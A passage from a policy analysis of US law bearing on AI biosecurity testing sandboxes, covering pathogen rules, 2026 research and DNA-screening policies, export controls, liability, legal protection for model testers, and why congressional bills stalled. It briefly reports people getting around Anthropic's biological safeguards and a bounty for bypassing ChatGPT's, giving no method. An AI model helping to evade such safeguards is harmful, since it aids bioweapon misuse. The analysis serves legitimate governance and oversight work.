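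Smallpox has its own, much stricter law. Nobody may make or possess the virus except under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and the minimum sentence is 25 years. The ban also covers derivatives of the main smallpox virus that share more than 85% of its genetic sequence, so an AI-designed version could be illegal too without that authority.

For most other agents, coverage depends on a list. A new AI-designed organism might not match any entry, so the registration rules might not apply even if it was dangerous. The general ban in section 175 would still cover it if someone wanted it as a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) says that no overarching, enforceable federal law governs laboratory safety, though the programme is a partial exception. It also notes that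 other federal policies generally do not cover privately funded research.

### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) moves away from lists and instead bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work that could seriously harm society and that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment. An independent federal panel must review research that only might have this result, and the review should normally take no more than 90 days.

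Purely computational work is mostly exempt from the policy. Researchers may build models and even use them to design new biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern", such as an institution in a country that the government has designated. But the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a computer-designed agent that could meet the definition. Section 175 draws roughly the same line between a design and a physical thing.

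This is sensible for most tests, but it means the policy doesn't require anyone to review the design work. A dangerous design is an information hazard even before anyone makes it, and the policy's definition of serious harm can include information hazards. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, and that group could recommend closing this gap.

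The policy's definition of a biological agent includes viruses that harm any "other living organism", so it literally covers bacteriophages, which kill bacteria. Changing which bacteria a phage infects would also match one of the seven outcomes. Most phage research would still fall outside the ban because it could not plausibly cause serious harm to society, but federally funded researchers would have to make that judgement and confirm it in writing.

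Research counts as potentially dangerous if experts would expect it to have more than a trivial chance of producing a listed outcome. AI makes this harder to judge because experts may have no firm expectations about an unfamiliar design. Pannu identified a similar problem in the safety guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which assume that a researcher deliberately chose each genetic change. She testified that NIH should clarify when a human biosafety expert reviews an AI-generated design. In a sandbox, the obvious time would be after the model produces the design and before anyone orders the DNA.

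The policy applies to institutions that receive federal life-sciences money. They must assess all their life-sciences research, not just the federally funded part, and report any potentially dangerous private work every year. Funding agencies must treat that information as proprietary where appropriate. An institution that violates the policy can lose its current funding and become ineligible for funding for up to five years. A company with no such funding is only encouraged to follow similar procedures.

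Much of the system was still new in late 2026. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) gives the policy's release date as 28 July, although the policy document is dated 20 July. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 days in another, which would put the deadline in mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. An earlier suspension of potentially dangerous federally funded work continues until the guidance and the review panel are in place, so an evaluator planning a test that involves such work would have to wait.

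### The November 2026 policy on DNA orders

A wet-lab test usually begins with an order for synthetic DNA. The White House policy of 5 November will require recipients of federal life-sciences money to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. According to NTI, those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify the customer and report flagged orders. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

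The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that NIST will verify the screening services and the Department of Health and Human Services will keep the list of approved suppliers. The 2024 rules, which the new policy replaces, mostly let suppliers vouch for themselves.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. These machines will have to block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised. A sandbox with its own machine would therefore still need screening, although NIST can set conditions for limited offline use. That exception could matter to a host that wants to keep its laboratory off the internet.

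Suppliers must keep their records for at least eight years, so an outside company would hold a list of the sequences that a sandbox's evaluators had ordered. Orders for harmless proxies would reveal little individually, but a series of them might show what the evaluators were trying to measure. The policy does not let the supplier delete those records early, so the host would need to arrange for the supplier to protect them.

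AI developers have no direct duties under the policy, and privately funded laboratories can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. S. 3741, the Cotton-Klobuchar bill, would extend screening to private buyers if Congress passed it.

### Foreign testers and secret information

Export controls can apply even if nothing leaves the United States. Showing controlled technical information to a foreign national in an American office counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, and may need a licence depending on the information and the person's nationality. Published research is generally exempt, but this exemption does not cover an unreleased model's weights or a confidential set of answers.

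An American host who invites a colleague from UK AISI to help mark a test would first have to find out whether the answers contain controlled technology and whether sharing it with Britain requires a licence. If the colleague sees only the final score, the host probably doesn't need a licence. The developer should also check whether export controls apply to the model itself, because the Commerce Department used them in 2026 to block two of Anthropic's models. The July policy leaves the export regulations in force, so approval under either one does not count as approval under the other.

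The 2009 executive order on classified information lets the government classify information that it owns, produces or controls if disclosure would damage national security. The government therefore generally cannot classify a company's own test results just because they are alarming. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but has no equivalent rule for biology.

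A company's results could become partly classified if its evaluators compared them with secret threat data. Staff without clearances might then be unable to read a full account of their own model's failures. The host can reduce this problem by keeping the model's answers and the government's comparison in separate files from the start.

### What protects the company?

A developer that hands a model to CAISI gives trade secrets to a federal agency. Existing law protects those secrets fairly well. A federal employee who discloses a company's confidential information without authority can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year and dismissed. The developer can also set contract terms, such as who may see the model and what happens to copies.

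The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but agencies may withhold classified material and confidential commercial information obtained from a company. The model's technical details would usually qualify for withholding. CAISI's own test scores are less clearly exempt, because CAISI produced them rather than obtaining them from the developer. If the parties have signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract with federal laboratories, the laboratory may protect commercially sensitive results for up to five years. A non-profit evaluator does not have to answer federal records requests, but any report it gives CAISI becomes a government record.

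#### What if the test reveals a danger?

No federal law requires developers to give CAISI the results of their biological safety tests, as Pannu pointed out in 2025. The Congressional Research Service describes a June 2026 proposal by Anthropic that would legally require developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency.

If a developer learned from a test that its model gave novices substantial help, released it anyway and someone used it in an attack, victims could cite the test in court as evidence that the company had known about the danger. A judge might order the company to produce the test report even if a confidentiality agreement covered it. The company might reply that the attacker, not the model, caused the harm. It is unclear how a court would rule.

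Unfortunately, this may make a company feel safer without the test. But ignorance would be a poor defence for a large developer, because its competitors run these tests routinely and victims could argue that it should have done the same. Running the test and acting on a bad result is safer, because a developer that tightened its safeguards and had an outsider check them would have good evidence of reasonable care.

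Lawmakers could encourage testing by preventing plaintiffs from using sandbox results in court, but victims would then find it harder to prove what a company knew. A narrower rule could protect a company only if it fixed the problems it found or withheld the model. The EU's regulatory sandbox can spare a company fines while leaving it liable for damage. Neither H.R. 9626 nor the governance sandbox in S. 3741 offers companies either kind of protection.

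Victims would probably struggle to sue the government for approving a dangerous model, because federal law bars most claims over officials' policy judgements. A private evaluator does not automatically share that immunity, so it would need insurance or a promise from the host to cover its costs.

### What protects outside testers?

Permission is a tester's best protection, and CAISI's staff have it under their memoranda with developers. OpenAI gives the public a more limited invitation. The Congressional Research Service reports that the company has offered up to $50,000 to people who find a general way past ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Those who accept such an invitation must still follow its rules.

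If people test a model without permission, its developer can close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract. Federal computer-crime law may also apply if they enter a system they have no right to use. Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy does not bind private companies. It also concerns the search for security flaws, so it may not cover someone measuring a model's knowledge of biology.

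Researchers who mean no harm still need permission to get around an AI company's safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some people had got around its biological safeguards, including blocks on users in certain regions. They had broken the company's rules, although according to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic described them as "working scientists" and did not claim that they meant any harm.

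Since 2024, AI researchers have asked developers to adopt a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or ban people who test models responsibly. This would be useful, and a company could do it without waiting for Congress. For biology, the promise would need firm limits, such as a ban on sharing dangerous answers and a duty to report them privately. No company could promise immunity from section 175 or the select agent rules, because those are criminal laws.

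### Two worked cases

In the first case, CAISI runs the 50 computer-based tasks about a harmless virus from the earlier example, and a British colleague helps mark the answers. Nobody makes or orders anything.

In the second, a university with federal funding tests the small company's protein-design model. The model redesigns a harmless enzyme to make it more stable, and the researchers order DNA for 40 of the designs. Each gene is about 900 nucleotides long. The researchers make the proteins in an ordinary university laboratory and measure how many work.

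| Rule | Computer-only test by CAISI | Wet-lab proxy test at a university |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention and section 175 | No breach, because the purpose is protective and nobody makes an agent | No breach, because the enzyme is harmless and the purpose is research |
| Select agent rules | Do not apply | Do not apply unless a design turns out to involve a listed agent or toxin |
| July 2026 research policy | Does not prohibit the test unless an entity of concern takes part | Researchers must assess the project and confirm in writing that it is not dangerous gain-of-function work |
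| November 2026 DNA policy | Does not apply | Once in force, the university must use a certified supplier, which screens all 40 orders |
| NIH safety guidelines | Do not apply | The university's biosafety committee checks the project if the guidelines cover it |
| Export controls | CAISI checks what the British colleague may see | The university checks any unpublished technology it shares with foreign staff |
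| Classification | Only if CAISI uses secret threat data | Unlikely |
| Contract with the developer | Permission to get past safeguards, and limits on copying the model | Ownership of the designs, and permission to publish |
| Public records | Federal law applies, with exemptions for trade secrets | Federal law covers what the university sends the government, and state law may cover a public university |

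The university has more paperwork, but little of it should stop a harmless test. But if the researchers replaced the enzyme with a protein from a dangerous virus, they would need to know whether the protein was a listed toxin, whether it could make an organism more harmful and whether the federal panel had to review the work. If they cannot answer those questions from the design alone, they should not order the DNA.

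## Why have the proposals not gone further?

The proposals have only partly stalled. Khanna's bill lapsed, but Congress enacted a narrower version of its sandbox as the section 236 pilot. Cotton and Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, which proposes a different kind of sandbox, and the number of companies with CAISI testing agreements grew from two in 2024 to five in 2026. There is still no dedicated facility with a legal mandate to test AI models against biological threats.

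Neither H.R. 9626 nor S. 3741 proposed such a facility, so Congress never rejected one. The evaluation programme in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closer, though the bill doesn't mention biology. The Congressional Research Service describes another Senate bill, S. 3952, that would have NIST develop evaluation tools for AI and would guard against the unintended use of AI to develop chemical and biological threats, but the description doesn't include a dedicated facility.

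Agencies could already be running a sandbox in secret, because CAISI's agreements allow classified testing and Congress can fund programmes through classified annexes to its bills. A general legal duty on AI companies to take part would be much harder to hide.

The sponsors and committees do not appear to have explained publicly why H.R. 9626 or S. 3741 went no further, so any explanation for those two bills is inference. The best guess for 2024 is that the proposals stalled partly because most bills do and partly because they had different aims. Disagreement about regulating AI probably mattered more in 2026, when senators gave some of their reasons publicly.

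### Most bills fail

H.R. 9626, the TEST AI Act, the Future of AI Innovation Act and the Department of Energy AI Act all lapsed with the last Congress. That is roughly what one would expect without knowing their contents, because only a few percent of the bills introduced in a typical Congress become law. If each bill had a 3% chance and the four were unrelated, all four would fail about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Khanna's standalone bill also had less than four months to pass before that Congress ended.

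Congress also had little time in 2026. Solender (2026) pointed out in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and that the House was about to leave for a six-week recess when concern about AI peaked in September. After the election, lawmakers concentrated on adding AI chip export limits to the annual defence act, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That left less time to add a sandbox to the same act.

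The low odds of a bill passing do not explain which ideas survived. In 2024 the sandbox plan was part of the defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year, but the negotiators still made the secure environment optional. NSCEB had already dropped the proposed NIST group on biological risk.

A researcher could compare the sandbox bills with other biotechnology bills from the same years that had similar sponsors and made similar progress in committee. If the other bills failed about as often, there would be little reason to look for causes specific to the sandbox bills.

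### Did the proposals lack a common constituency?

The three kinds of sandbox help different groups. A drug start-up might want the computers and laboratories of a development sandbox, while a company selling DNA might want a say in the rules that a governance sandbox tests. Neither has an obvious reason to lobby for the third kind, a facility where tests might show that an AI model is dangerous.

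The proposals also went to different committees. The Armed Services committees handled the defence provisions, while S. 3741 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator John Hickenlooper has suggested a select committee to bring AI policy together. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a similar idea.

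A company can support biosecurity legislation without supporting a sandbox, as OpenAI has done. On 15 September 2026 it endorsed the SCALE Biology Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Web of Biological Data Act, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*. OpenAI said the bills would help prevent AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons and synthetic viruses.

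The SCALE Biology Act is the measurement bill that overlaps with S. 3741, and the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act appears to match S. 4069, the Senate bill on preparing biological datasets for AI. Judging by its title, the Web of Biological Data Act also concerns data. Reuters does not mention a testing environment in any of the three bills, and it is unclear whether they would create one. Better data and measurements could still make tests more reliable.

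OpenAI also backed part of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, but did not endorse the whole bill. According to Reuters, the part it backed would require leading companies to embed independent evaluators. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* says an independent organisation would have to decide whether a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough. This provision is much closer to capability testing than the three data bills are, but evaluators working inside companies would not need a public facility, and an audit of a company's protocols might involve no new biological tests.

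Some evidence also counts against this explanation. NSCEB's staff listed both the development sandbox and the NIST risk group in January 2024, and the commission later endorsed S. 3741. Klobuchar co-sponsored S. 3741 and worked on the Senate's main AI safety bill. The same people could therefore have supported a combined proposal. The commission's internal records might show whether it dropped the risk group because it expected opposition, and lobbying disclosures could show whether different organisations worked on each bill.

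### Did voluntary testing make a law seem less urgent?

Hawley gave this idea some support in September 2026, when he said he thought the administration was already doing some of the testing in his bill "informally", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). A lawmaker who is less worried about AI could easily conclude that informal testing is enough. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that AI companies could "self-police", although he was talking about slowing development, not biological tests.

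Hawley, by contrast, welcomed the existing tests but wanted a formal process so that they would continue. He and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", Solender reports. On 9 September, OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, also called for mandatory national rules, including testing standards and independent assessments, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

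The timing also does not fit well with the idea that voluntary testing removed the urgency for legislation. CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements in August 2024, after the House had passed the sandbox plan and the Senate committee had written its own version. Voluntary testing then expanded in 2026, the same year that members of Congress proposed several new AI safety bills. They would probably have proposed fewer if testing had removed the urgency.

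Voluntary testing may still have affected which kind of law seemed necessary. Members might see little reason to pay for a new facility when CAISI already has access to the models. The best evidence for this would be a member or committee aide saying they opposed a specific testing bill because CAISI was already doing the testing.

### The White House and the Senate talks

President Trump opposes most new regulation of AI and can veto a bill. On 14 September 2026 he posted that AI needs no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Roll Call. His administration did send Congress a legislative framework in March. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists the framework's topics as protecting children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, and does not include biosecurity among them.

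Trump's post came while Cruz, Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety law, the Senate's most serious attempt that year. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* reported that Cruz had been considering a committee session on AI bills for 29 July, but that it depended on finding bipartisan agreement. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

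Under the draft, the commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could have sent government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The negotiators debated whether the government should be able to go to federal court to block a model it considered unsafe, and whether to stop states from enforcing some of their AI laws. Reuters' account does not mention biological or nuclear weapons, though both seem to fit the "consequential threats" that Thune wanted to address.

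Other proposals would have given the work to different bodies. The table draws on descriptions from Roll Call, Reuters and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

| Proposal | Main requirement | Who would examine the models |
|---|---|---|
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft | Developers show that they are taking reasonable precautions | Government auditors sent by the commerce secretary |
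| FRONTIER Act | Large developers publish safety frameworks and undergo audits | Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Developers take part in a federal evaluation programme | The Energy Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers keep a way to shut down advanced systems | No examiner described |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST develops ways to find and control AI agents | No examiner described |

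None of these descriptions includes a biological laboratory. The first three proposals would give someone outside the company a formal role in checking it. CAISI cannot now enforce that part of a capability-testing sandbox.

#### Why did the talks stall?

Senators disagreed about how far the bill should go, according to Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations. Roll Call reports that she wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

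AI companies also influenced the talks. At one point the three senators were close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. Newsquawk was relaying a Punchbowl report based on unnamed sources, so this evidence is weaker than the senators' own statements.

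By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). He said the committee could not consider it until after the November election.

Cruz's stated reason was disagreement between the parties, not a veto threat. Trump's opposition may have made senators less willing to compromise on a bill he was unlikely to sign. But the reported disputes were about state laws, disclosure and the government's powers over companies. Any of these could have ended the talks even if every senator wanted models tested for biological risk.

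#### What has changed since September?

Democrats won both chambers in November, with majorities that Lau and colleagues put at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Cruz told reporters he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV. AP reported on 4 December that there was still no clear consensus on which core ideas a final law could include.

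Senate Democrats will need four Republican votes to reach 60. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 more House members to override him. Outright White House opposition would therefore be a serious obstacle in 2027.

This explanation is a poor one for 2024, when President Joe Biden signed the pilot into law. It also fits S. 3741 badly, because that bill mainly regulates companies that sell DNA, and the Trump administration tightened DNA screening for federally funded researchers in November 2026. The administration has also come to support some government control over unreleased AI models since such models proved able to hack computer networks, according to UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological*, which summarises a Washington Post report.

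A veto threat against a specific testing bill would be strong evidence for this explanation. So would a bill that had been stuck for months and then passed soon after Trump endorsed it.

### Biodefence offices have lost staff

At the end of the Biden administration, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security, according to three former officials who spoke anonymously and are cited in ChinaTechNews' *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). Under Trump, the team shrank so much that at times nobody there worked only on biological threats, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed*, which also relays the Post's reporting.

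The Post also reported that the administration had closed a health security unit at the NSA and broken up teams at the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The people still working on biosecurity at the White House included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time researcher, an Air Force doctor and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field.

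Other government bodies also lost staff. The White House's Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy had 15 employees in 2024 and two in 2026, according to *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (SEJ, 2026). *NIAID Staffers Ordered to Remove Biodefense, Pandemic Preparedness Language on Website* (Van Beusekom, 2026) reports that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lost about 20% of its workforce after January 2025, and that staff members told Nature the NIH's infectious disease institute was likely to give biodefence a lower priority. The institute spends about a third of its $6.6 billion budget on dangerous pathogens and other emerging threats.

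The White House team had helped coordinate agencies whose responsibilities overlap. A capability-testing sandbox would need that kind of coordination, because one agency has the agreements with AI companies, others have the laboratories, and still others know about the threats. With nobody at the White House working on it full-time, an agency might find it hard to get the others to contribute.

These accounts give much stronger evidence of the cuts than of any delay to a sandbox, and none of them mentions the section 236 pilot. The cuts came after Congress had chosen the pilot, so they cannot explain that choice. The shortage of money began with the proposals themselves, since neither H.R. 9626 nor the sandbox section of S. 3741 authorised any.

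The executive branch also kept working on biosecurity, issuing major policies on high-risk research and DNA screening in 2026. A White House spokesperson told the Post that its commitment to AI and biological safety was "clear and ongoing". UNN reports that OpenAI briefed the White House and about six agencies on biological threats. At the Pentagon, a former health official was helping to analyse billions of possible antibody changes with AI, for defence against pandemics and biological weapons. This sounds like the kind of work section 236 was meant to support, but it is unclear whether it is part of the pilot.

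Congress could ask the Defense Department how many people work on the pilot and whether it has missed any deadlines. A missed deadline that the department blamed on a lack of staff would be good evidence that the cuts mattered. Without such an answer, the link between the cuts and the absence of a testing facility is only plausible.

### Experts disagree about the size of the risk

Lawmakers who want to wait can cite experts in support. The Congressional Research Service lists continued reliance on the executive branch as one of Congress's options, and notes that some people have played down what AI can currently do in biology. By contrast, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that capabilities once limited to state programmes are increasingly available to others. The laboratory trials so far are too small and too old to settle the disagreement.

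Yet uncertainty is also a good reason to build a testing facility. A senator who thinks the danger is exaggerated and one who thinks it is urgent could both vote to measure it. They would disagree more about a law that restricted models before anyone had tested them. The case for a development sandbox also depends little on the size of the risk, because its main purpose is to produce useful defence products.

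The politicians who dismissed AI risks most loudly in September were mostly responding to claims that AI itself would destroy humanity. Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and Johnson said warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated. Neither remark addressed whether a chatbot could help someone produce a virus.

The next laboratory trials could help show how much expert disagreement has held the proposals back. If a trial with 2026 models found a large effect and a testing bill quickly gained sponsors, the earlier uncertainty would seem to have been a real obstacle. If experts largely agreed on the result and Congress still did nothing, the main obstacle would probably be political.
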